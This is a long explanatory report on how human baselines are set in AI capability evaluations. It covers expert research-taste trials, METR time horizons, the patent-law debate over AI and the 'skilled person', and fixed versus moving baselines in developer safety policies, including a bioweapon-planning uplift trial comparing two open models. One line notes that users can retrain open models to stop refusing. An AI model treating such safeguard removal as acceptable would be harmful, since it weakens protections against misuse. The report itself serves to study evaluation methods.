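The interviewees suggested measuring people's skill with AI when recruiting them, dividing them by experience before assigning them to groups, giving everyone some training, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Dividing people by experience seems the best default, because it gives both groups the same mix of experience and lets evaluators report results for skilled and unskilled users separately.

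Training matters more when a decision has lasting consequences. One interviewee distinguished how well people can use AI for a task today from how well they will use it a few years after a model's release, when they have had time to improve. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't take them back, so it should care a great deal about how well people will use the model in later years. Evaluators can train participants for several weeks to better estimate that later skill, although nobody knows what experienced users will be doing by then.

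Skill at prompting AI also affects the human baseline whenever experts may use it. If a panel of expert virologists scores badly with an AI assistant, the cause could be their knowledge of virology or the way they prompted the assistant. Recording how often each expert uses AI would help evaluators tell which.

### TasteVal: AI help with coding but not with research decisions

Evaluators can allow AI help for one part of a task and forbid it for another, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did with human experts doing a research task in *TasteVal*. They wanted to measure experimental research taste, which is how well people and models design experiments and interpret the results. In ordinary AI research, this ability is hard to separate from programming, because a researcher with excellent ideas who codes slowly may get worse results than a colleague with mediocre ideas who codes faster.

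Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher is either a person or the model under test, and describes each experiment in words. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the program, runs it and reports the results without being told whether the Researcher is human. A separate AI monitor checks each description before the Coder sees it, to make sure the Researcher hasn't left any research decisions to the Coder.

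The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks, which included selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the relevant literature, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours of elapsed time.

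The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model needed:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time for the same score

A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval began at 0.76, so it may have been no faster than the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

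Because every Researcher had the same Coder, differences in programming skill can't explain these results. The split also made it easier to see how the Researchers' methods differed. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

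The arrangement is somewhat unrealistic, because researchers normally learn from writing their own code and reading its output. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this matters by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier hardly changed, at 0.84 with the split and 0.80 without it. Losing direct contact with their code might hinder human researchers more than it hinders a model.

Barring experts from AI help with design is a bigger departure from normal work, since many researchers in 2026 would discuss an experiment with a chatbot before running it. The result for Opus 5.5 is evidence that it designs experiments better than experts who rely on their own judgement and have an AI write their code, but it is weaker evidence about experts who work with AI throughout. The ban is also hard to enforce over several days. Any expert who broke it would probably have raised the baseline, making the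 models look worse.

Two other choices made the human standard demanding. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline, with an average of three experts per task. As with the ten invented experts, the best of three sets a much higher standard than a typical expert would. An expert's run also cost far more, at $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. For the price of one expert run, a developer could run the model 32 times and keep the best result.

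Knowing the exact scoring method is also a form of help. In the main experiment, Researchers could check their progress with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts behind the baseline had known the scoring method, so the lower figure is unfair to the model. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

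### Human time as a yardstick

Evaluators also use how long tasks take people to measure models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model should succeed in half of its attempts. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

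METR estimates the horizon in four steps:

1. It hires skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model.
2. It combines the times of those who succeed into one figure for the task.
3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the one that put models and tests on a single scale, with the horizon in place of the model's capability and the human time in place of the test's difficulty:

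chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log horizon − log human time)))

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The people doing them are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, so they are closer to ordinary practitioners than to leading specialists. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If these engineers took half as long on every task, using their times would halve every model's horizon.

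METR's contractors also start without knowing the code, so they spend time learning what someone who works on it every day already knows. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Suppose an engineer who knew the code could do the same work in 40 minutes. A model that succeeds at such tasks half the time would have a horizon of two hours measured against the contractor, but 40 minutes measured against the engineer. The 40-minute figure is better for judging whether a model can take over an engineer's job. The contractor is the better comparison for some cyberattacks, because an outsider who breaks into a company's systems doesn't know them either.

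The baseline time also depends on how a study treats failed attempts. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours. But if the third person was making an honest attempt, the task would have taken them more than eight hours, and the geometric mean for all three would be more than ∛(2 × 4 × 8), or four hours.

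Longer human times make a model look more capable, since the tasks it completes count as harder. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. By leaving those attempts out, METR therefore probably understates the models' capabilities, unless most of the failures came from boredom or broken equipment. The same analysis found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring for forecasting progress, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know how long its horizon is.

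Human times also depend on whether people may use AI. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR let people use language models on one group of machine-learning tasks, whereas WeirdML's own baseline is a median AI researcher with no AI help. People with AI help finish sooner, so a model measured against them gets a shorter horizon. "Time on a task" is also becoming harder to define. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. If a programmer supervises three agents for three hours and each finishes one task, an evaluator could count either three hours per task or one.

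### Tasks that take people days

Human completion times are least reliable for the tasks needed to measure the strongest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR has more often had to guess how long people would take on them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

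When a model succeeds at nearly everything in a test, small decisions by the analysts have large effects on its estimated time horizon. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks taking about two minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

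*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Measuring them properly would mean paying several skilled people to spend a week or more on each task, and some of those people would fail.

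Some of the new tasks have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff judged the results. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", but that the staff found none of the models' designs good enough to use. Knowing that a person would need two weeks to make such a design would not help an evaluator much in judging it. The evaluator would also need designs that skilled people made in that time, graded by the same staff.

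## Whether AI tools raise the ordinary level of skill in patent law

Once evaluators let experts use AI, the expert baseline depends on which AI tools the evaluators treat as a normal part of the job. Patent lawyers have the same problem with the person of ordinary skill, the hypothetical practitioner used to judge whether an invention is obvious. If engineers in a field routinely ask a language model for design ideas, a patent examiner has to decide whether this hypothetical person does too. Assuming that they do would make more inventions obvious, so fewer would qualify for patents.

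### What the USPTO asked

The USPTO published its request for comments on 30 April 2024 and gave the public 90 days to reply. Six of its fifteen questions were about the skilled person. It asked whether the "person" has to be human, how examiners could tell which AI tools are in common use, and whether they should presume that the skilled person knows and uses them. It also asked about timing, because examiners judge obviousness as of a past date and an AI model may have been trained on later information. The USPTO said it had not taken a position on these questions.

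People had already disagreed about whether AI raises the level of skill. In a consultation that began in 2019, some respondents argued that AI could not affect the level because a machine isn't a person. Others expected the level to rise once ordinary AI systems became widely available, though some warned that this had not yet happened in every field. At a USPTO meeting in June 2022, panellists said that the availability of AI would raise the level of skill. One thought a higher bar might be appropriate, particularly where using AI was common practice. Another was unsure how much AI should matter, because examiners always judge obviousness against specific earlier disclosures.

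Even if the skilled person has to be human, examiners still need to decide which tools that person has.

### The case for a higher level of skill

The technology trade group CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* that AI had already raised ordinary skill in some fields and would probably do so in more. It compared AI to computer-aided design software, which raised ordinary skill in the fields where it was available. Courts expect more of a modern engineer than of an eighteenth-century one, who was no less intelligent but had less education and worse tools.

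CCIA did not want a single rule for all technology, because AI's effect on the ordinary level of skill would depend on how people in each field use it and would change over time. Examiners could learn how a field uses AI by visiting companies, which they already do under a USPTO training programme. CCIA also recognised that AI sometimes produces far more suggestions than anyone could try. In that case, an invention would not be obvious merely because it was one of the suggestions.

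Other respondents proposed evidence that examiners could look for. According to Baker Botts, the engineering association IEEE suggested considering how much AI had sped up innovation in a field or made its technology more sophisticated. Both are versions of factors that the Federal Circuit already uses.

The purpose of the obviousness rule supports counting AI tools as part of ordinary skill, because the public gains little from patents on work that ordinary engineers would have done anyway. If those engineers can now solve a problem in an afternoon by asking an AI system, a standard that ignored the system would allow patents on routine work.

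### Doubts about raising the standard

CCIA and the Intellectual Property Owners Association differ mainly in emphasis. In *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024), the owners' association argued that existing law is sufficient and that AI should not change how examiners analyse obviousness. But it accepted that AI might enhance the skilled person's abilities, and suggested counting the tools that people in the field could get and frequently used when the inventor filed the application. CCIA also wanted examiners to proceed field by field under the existing statute. However, CCIA wanted the USPTO to tell examiners that the skilled person has access to AI, while the owners' association wanted safeguards before examiners relied on it.

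Baker Botts reports that other respondents wanted no increase in the level of skill because AI, like calculators and computers, merely extends abilities that people already have. CCIA made almost the same comparison but reached the opposite conclusion. CCIA had the better argument, because an engineer with design software can do things that an engineer with a slide rule can't, and obviousness depends on what the engineer can do.

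The Innovation Alliance, another respondent, made the stronger point that the law already presumes the skilled person has access to all the relevant prior art, so an AI system that finds documents faster adds nothing. This seems right about searching, but AI systems also write code, run simulations and suggest ways to combine what they find.

The presumption also covers only "analogous" art, meaning art that is from the inventor's own field or relevant to the same problem. CCIA expected AI to widen this category. A system for modelling semiconductors might well draw on metallurgy, though probably not on paint manufacturing. The owners' association replied that a faster way of searching distant fields gives nobody a reason to search them. This argument is sound for a search engine, which a person has to tell which field to search, but weaker for a model that suggests the distant field unprompted.

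Hindsight is a more practical worry. If an examiner in 2026 asks a current model whether an invention from 2020 was obvious, the model may have learned from the patent application or from products based on it, which would make the invention seem more obvious than it was in 2020. The owners' association would allow a model into the analysis only if it was available before the filing date and its developer had trained it only on material from before that date. Any information the model used when answering would also have to predate the filing.

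Those conditions are strict but possible to meet. epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach* points out that anyone can download and archive a model such as Meta's Llama 2, then run it years later. Examiners couldn't run a model that a company had hosted only on its own servers and has since withdrawn. CCIA would avoid the problem by having examiners consider the general rise in skill and mostly set aside the output of particular models.

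AUTM (2024), an association for people who bring university research to market, feared that too high a standard would make breakthroughs unpatentable. It warned against creating a "superhuman PHOSITA" (the acronym for the skilled person). Its members filed more than 160,000 patents for academic inventors between 2013 and 2022, so they have a lot at stake. AUTM argued that people can absorb only so much information, so the bar for changing what counts as obvious should be high. But it would expect the skilled person to know about any tool that practitioners can find and get access to, whether or not most of them use it.

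In *Response to the USPTO Request for Comments*, Kahwaji (2024), a doctoral candidate at the University of East Anglia, took two positions that opposing sides usually hold. Kahwaji wanted the patent system to stay centred on humans, but also to assume that the skilled person has access to publicly available AI tools and even sophisticated exclusive ones. Without this assumption, an inventor with a private AI system could patent discoveries that look impressive only because nobody else has the system. In return, inventors would have to disclose the AI tools needed to make and use their inventions. Otherwise, the skilled person would be assumed to have tools that actual practitioners have never heard of.

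### Abbott's inventive machine

The law professor Ryan Abbott had proposed a much larger change several years earlier in *Everything Is Obvious*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. He began with a modest amendment, under which courts would add a sixth factor, "technologies used by active workers", to the Federal Circuit's five factors for determining the level of skill. The skilled person would then have whatever software the average researcher in the field has.

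The larger change would come once researchers in a field normally used "inventive machines". Abbott means AI systems whose contribution would qualify them as inventors if they were people. From then on, the machine would itself become the skilled person. A judge or examiner would apply the new standard in three steps:

1. Find out how widely people in the field use inventive machines.
2. If such machines are the standard means of research, choose one or more to represent the average worker.
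3. Decide whether those machines would find the invention obvious.

Abbott would require applicants to disclose when a machine had done an inventor's work, which would supply evidence for the first step. For the last step, Abbott suggests asking whether the machines could reproduce the invention. Examiners might give a machine the public information from before the filing date and a day to work on the problem. Some limit is necessary, because a machine that produced semi-random designs for millions of years might reproduce almost anything. Abbott thinks this test could be more objective than guessing what an imaginary person would have thought.

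A dispute between Mobil and Amoco over petroleum-refining catalysts shows how the standard would change. The trial court decided that the skilled person had at least a master's degree in chemistry or chemical engineering, or the equivalent, and two or three years' experience. Under the sixth factor, that chemist might also have an AI system that stores details of every known catalyst and tests variations. A new catalyst could then be obvious if it closely resembled one used in another industry. In Abbott's later scenario, chemists describe the catalyst they want and a machine designs it, so the court would consider what is obvious to the machine.

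Choosing the machine would raise some of the same difficulties as choosing a panel of experts. If one system had 35% of the market and another 20%, a court could use either or both. Abbott would prefer to refuse a patent only if the invention was obvious to both systems, so that the developer of a better machine could still earn patents. This rule sets a lower standard than using only the best machine, and each machine added to the group can only lower it further.

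Abbott argues that as machines improve, every invention may eventually be obvious to commonly used computers. Patents would then end, at least in their present form. Abbott accepts this outcome because a society in which the average worker can invent may no longer need patents to encourage invention.

### Replies to Abbott

The patent law blog Written Description published two responses. The first, *Ryan Abbott on Machines as IP* (2017), questioned whether courts need a separate machine standard, since they could consider what an ordinary person using the field's ordinary machines would find obvious. Abbott agrees that the result would be the same, but prefers the machine as the standard because it would be doing the inventive work.

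The second response, Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), raised a difficulty with the reproducibility test. Somebody has to tell the machine what problem to solve, and identifying the problem is often the hard part of inventing. In *KSR*, for instance, an examiner who asked a machine to put an electronic sensor on the fixed pivot of Asano's pedal would already have supplied most of the idea. The test's result would depend on the examiner's wording as well as the machine's ability.

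The same response observed that few cases seem to depend on exactly how skilled the hypothetical person is. *Daiichi Sankyo* is an exception, because replacing the family doctor with an ear specialist reversed the result. But that change was to the person's kind of work, and a court might find it harder to decide what difference it makes to give the same person a better tool.

Written Description would rather judge obviousness by whether people would have produced the invention without the prospect of a patent. This differs from asking how hard the idea was to think of. For example, a promising drug compound may be easy to identify, especially with a computer, but a company may still need a patent to recover the cost of clinical trials. Raising the skilled person's abilities would deny patents to such drugs without making the trials cheaper.

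In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) agrees with Abbott that far more inventions could be obvious to a skilled person with AI, but expects some to remain patentable. Perritt distinguishes methodical experiments, which AI can imitate, from sudden insights, which Perritt thinks it cannot have. The claim about insights is doubtful, and it would be risky to rest the future of patent law on a limit that better models could remove. Courts would also struggle to tell whether an invention came from a flash of insight. In 1941, the Supreme Court required a "flash of creative genius", but Congress abandoned that test in 1952, partly because critics found it vague and subjective. Perritt's version is less open to that criticism because it predicts which inventions will be unpredictable and does not change the legal test.

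### What authorities have decided since

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have settled whether AI tools raise the skilled person's level. The USPTO issued obviousness guidelines two months before its request, but they did not address AI use, as the law firm Manatt noted in *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI*. In November 2025, the USPTO issued its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, which describes AI systems as tools that human inventors use. It determines who the USPTO will treat as an inventor, but not whether the skilled person is assumed to have the same tools. The guidance binds only examiners, not the courts or the USPTO's own appeal board, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

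USPTO officials discussed the skilled person again in a webinar on 29 April 2026. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026) reports that they were monitoring what a skilled person can do with AI and might issue guidance. The USPTO was also developing AI tools to help examiners assess obviousness. Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* reports that officials had told the tools' developers to assume a conventional skilled person without a wide-ranging AI system. This instruction is the clearest sign of the USPTO's current practice, but it is not a legal ruling, and officials said they were still watching the case law.

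European law uses the term "inventive step" for much the same requirement. *Chapter VII* of the European Patent Office (EPO) examination guidelines describes the skilled person as having average knowledge and ability and being aware of what was common general knowledge at the relevant date. *epi Information* notes that the guidelines allow the skilled person's tools to change over time, so language models might count among those tools in some fields but not in others. A new edition of the guidelines took effect in April 2026, but Mathys & Squire (2026) describe its additions on AI as information about the EPO's own use of AI.

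European examiners also consider what the skilled person *would* have done, not just what they *could* have done. Carpmaels & Ransford's *AI and inventive step* (2026) calls this distinction particularly important for inventions made with AI. A model's ability to produce a solution does not show that the skilled person would have asked for it or picked it out from many other suggestions. But *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold* (Clarke-Williams, January 2026) reports that an EPO judge thought the standard might need to change as AI spreads.

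In Britain, the Supreme Court held in *Thaler v. Comptroller-General* (2023) that an inventor must be a natural person. It did not settle what software the skilled person is assumed to use. British courts treat information as common general knowledge when most people in a field know and accept it. This suggests that they would look for widespread use of an AI tool before assuming that the skilled person has it.

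### Three tests and two tugboats

The submissions and later commentary suggest three possible tests for deciding when a tool counts:

- **Availability:** the tool exists and practitioners could get it.
- **Common use:** practitioners in the field normally use it.
- **Effect:** it changes what they can do.

AUTM's approach to knowledge of a tool is closest to an availability test. Abbott's sixth factor and the position of AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, are both common-use tests. In *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI Assisted Inventions*, AIPPI explains that its skilled person uses AI only if people would expect this of the average person in the field. IEEE's suggestion is closer to an effect test, because it concerns how much AI has changed the pace and sophistication of work. The owners' association requires both availability and frequent use.

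A test based on availability and one based on common use can give opposite results, as they did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case about negligence at sea. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio that could reliably receive weather forecasts. Suitable sets were available at a modest price, but only one towing company had fitted them to its tugs. Other tugs whose masters had received the forecast sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater.

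The federal appeals court in New York held the owner of the two tugs liable, even though the tugs were not unusual by the standard of common use. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so the court could not rely on an industry's habits alone to define reasonable care. The radio would also have met an effect test, because the forecast helped persuade other masters to seek shelter.

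The case does not show that patent law should count every available tool. Negligence law sets a standard people ought to meet, and holding tug owners to it encourages them to buy radios. The obviousness rule, by contrast, is meant to identify inventions that would have appeared anyway. An AI system that hardly anyone in a field uses does little to make an invention appear, even if people would be wise to use it.

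The best argument for judging AI tools in patent law by availability rather than common use is that courts already presume the skilled person knows even an obscure public article, whatever people in the field customarily read. An answer that anyone could get by typing one question into a free chatbot is arguably almost as public. But the article existed before the invention, while the chatbot's answer may not have existed if nobody had asked the question. Common use therefore seems the better test for tools, except where somebody had already published the answer.

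Common use is not easy to measure either. Companies often keep their research methods secret, and a survey's figures may be out of date by the time it is published. Abbott's disclosure requirement would help, but it would cover only people who apply for patents.

### Why a more skilled person cuts both ways

Whichever test courts adopt, assuming that the skilled person has AI tools would affect enablement as well as obviousness. Suppose a chemist following a patent's instructions must test 300 compounds to find one that works, and an AI system cuts this to 20. A court that assumed the skilled person had the system would be more likely to find the instructions sufficient. But it would also be more likely to find the invention obvious if the system could have led the chemist to the compound without the patent.

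Written Description's first response to Abbott therefore predicted fewer patents, but with broader claims and less detailed descriptions. The two effects may differ in size. CCIA noted that AI can already write code to solve a stated problem, which reduces the experimentation a software patent requires. This helps a programmer carry out a method the patent describes, but it may not help anyone think of the method. CCIA thought that in drug discovery, AI might instead produce many unworkable candidates that people would still have to test.

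Tools can have a similar double effect in an uplift study. If everyone gets an AI coding assistant, the control group can do more without the model under test, which reduces the measured uplift. But the group with the model can also carry out more of its suggestions, which increases the uplift. An evaluator therefore can't assume that better tools for everyone will make a model look safer.

### One baseline under the three tests

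Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often working microbiologists can work out why a harmless yeast culture has stopped growing. Without AI, they succeed 40% of the time. They could use any of three AI tools:

| Tool | Microbiologists who use it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search tool | 80% | 40% |
| General chatbot | 55% | 55% |
| Specialist laboratory assistant | 5% | 65% |

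For simplicity, suppose that nobody uses both the chatbot and the laboratory assistant, that combining tools gives no extra benefit, and that users and non-users are equally skilled without AI.

Under the availability test, all three tools count, so the baseline is 65%. If common use means use by more than half the field, the search tool and the chatbot count, and the baseline is 55%. Under the effect test, the search tool does not count but the laboratory assistant does, so the baseline is again 65%.

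The availability and effect tests give the same figure because adding a tool that has no effect doesn't change the score. The effect test is therefore most useful for identifying which tools are worth debating. Here the evaluator can ignore the search tool, but has to decide whether the baseline should include an assistant that only 5% of microbiologists use.

A fourth option is to let each microbiologist bring their usual tools. The average would then be:

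(5% × 65) + (55% × 55) + (40% × 40) = 49.5%

If novices with a new model succeed 52% of the time, they narrowly outperform microbiologists using their usual tools (49.5%) but fall short of the 55% and 65% baselines. The 49.5% baseline is the fairest comparison for a claim about ordinary practitioners, because the common-use baseline includes chatbot access for the 45% of the field who don't use the chatbot.

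The availability test makes more sense when the evaluator is worried about a well-resourced team, which would look for the best tool it could get even if few honest microbiologists used it. The evaluator would have to give participants the laboratory assistant and time to learn it, since the 65% comes from people who already use it and a newcomer might do much worse at first.

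## Choosing a fixed date or a moving comparison

Any list of permitted tools goes out of date, so an evaluator also has to decide which year's tools the people in the baseline can use. A fixed-date baseline is what people could do with the tools of a named past year, or with no generative AI. A moving baseline is what they can do with the tools available now, including other AI models.

In the invented example, novices succeed 30% of the time with the new model. How much of that counts as uplift depends on what they would have had otherwise:

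| What novices have instead of the new model | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 8% | 22 points |
| Today's tools without generative AI | 10% | 20 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 15% | 15 points |
| The best AI models the public can already use | 28% | 2 points |

A developer could accurately report any of these figures, but a reader who saw only the two-point figure might think that AI was of little use to novices, while one who saw only the 22-point figure might think that withholding this model would remove most of the danger.

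### The dates in developers' policies

The three large developers use different reference points, and sometimes more than one in the same policy:

| Developer | What it wants to measure | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Help for its own researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Replacement of a scarce specialist in novel weapons work | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example |
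| Anthropic | Acceleration of AI research | Progress without significant help from AI |
| Google | Misuse, including biological and cyber threats | No generative AI |
| Google | Acceleration of AI research | Historical rates of progress |

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a 2021 baseline excludes the chatbots that most people know, while a 2023 baseline includes GPT-4. A new model that helped people exactly as much as GPT-4 did would show no uplift over the best models of 2023, but might show a large uplift over the tools of 2021.

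Google's reference point has no year. It excludes generative AI but presumably allows today's search engines, databases and published papers. A strict 2021 baseline would also exclude five years of publications. OpenAI's clause covers only "tools", so an evaluator has to decide whether a paper from 2024 counts as one. Google's rule is similarly unclear about scientific software. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of the protein-structure system, uses a diffusion model, the same kind of generative method that produces images, so a rule against generative AI might exclude software that many structural biologists now consider ordinary.

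For AI research, the developers mostly compare rates of progress. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the rate of progress has doubled compared with the fastest extended period it has seen without significant help from AI. Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, Anthropic would expect a year at double the rate to multiply it by 81 rather than 18.

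Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, need no reference year because they describe what a model can do alone. OpenAI was still applying this threshold in September 2026 as it prepared to release Astra.

OpenAI's test for deciding which dangers to track also refers to 2021. A danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. Without a fixed date, "existing tools" could include last year's chatbots. A danger would then stop being new as soon as several chatbots could contribute to it, and OpenAI could stop tracking it just as it became widespread. OpenAI may choose different dates when it finishes rewriting the framework, most of which is from December 2023, according to Constantin.

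### Where other companies' models come in

OpenAI and Google also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, but they do so when choosing safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. It would have to judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

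Google's rule is looser. When Google decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable, it can consider that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then probably add little risk. The rule doesn't require Google to announce that it has done so or to stay ahead of the other developer.

Reflection, the company that developed the Beam model, uses the moving comparison earlier, in rating how dangerous the model is. Under its policy, a "Limited" rating means that a model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar models whose weights are public. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam this rating for biological weapons, along with the following test scores:

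| Test | Beam | Best of 12 other open models | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | 52.0% | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 60.7% | 31% |

Beam is unremarkable compared with the other models, but it scored well above the experts on all four tests. On the last test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts. As Reflection points out, these scores don't establish that Beam gives anyone uplift, but they show how a model can earn a reassuring rating because its competitors are equally capable. OpenAI and Google avoid this by measuring capability against a fixed reference before they consider the competition, so readers can learn that a model has crossed a threshold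 even if the company then relaxes its safeguards.

The argument for considering other models is that one company can't control the rest. When Anthropic changed its policy in 2026, it made the related argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. Similarly, Reflection could not have made Kimi K3, a capable Chinese model with public weights, unavailable by withholding Beam.

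But marginal risks don't add up to the total. Suppose ten companies have each released an equally dangerous open model. Each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make almost no difference, because nine others would remain. Yet the ten models together could have made an attack much more likely. A marginal figure therefore suits a decision about one release, but a government deciding how much to spend on pandemic defences, or whether to regulate all ten companies, needs the total.

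### Beam against Kimi K3

In its November 2026 report, Reflection described a trial that measured Beam's marginal risk directly. An outside firm recruited people with no more than an undergraduate education, none of it in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting. The models had aliases, so participants didn't know which one they were using.

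Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, relying only on their assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work. A specialist graded each plan on 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan successfully progressed through the necessary stages.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
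| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, that one participant could move the averages a lot, and that the trial covered only one pathogen. It also noted that a written plan doesn't show whether someone has the laboratory skill, materials or equipment to carry it out. It treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

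The trial weakly supports the claim that Beam helps novices no more than Kimi K3 does. But some of the difference may come from refusals. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Refusals offer limited protection in an open model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, which is a claim about a fixed baseline. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift from either model. The many zeros suggest that most people like these would make no progress in five hours. But if novices without AI would always score zero, the person who scored 56 presumably did so because of Kimi K3. One such result in ten people gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of under 1% to about 45%. That person's score matters more than the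 median if the concern is that a few people might succeed.

A third group of ten, with a search engine but no generative AI, would have let Reflection make both comparisons, but neither would have been precise with so few people.

### How small steps add up

A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the danger of a moving baseline a "boiling frog" problem. If evaluators keep updating the baseline, each comparison may look harmless while absolute capability rises a long way.

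Suppose 5% of novices can complete a safe substitute task with the AI models available today. Six new models then appear one after another, and each raises the success rate by a fifth:

5% × 1.2⁶ = 14.9%

| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | | |
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 7.2% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
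| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 10.4% | 1.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 12.4% | 2.1 points | 7.4 points |
| 6 | 14.9% | 2.5 points | 9.9 points |

The success rate has tripled, but no release raised it by more than 2.5 points over the previous one. If the developer's policy called for stronger safeguards whenever a release raised the rate by half, none of the six would have triggered them.

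A series of ordinary-sized trials, each comparing a model with its predecessor, would also probably find no significant difference at any step. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 6%, an evaluator would need about 8,000 people in each group, compared with about 140 in each for the full rise from 5% to 14.9%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants in total.

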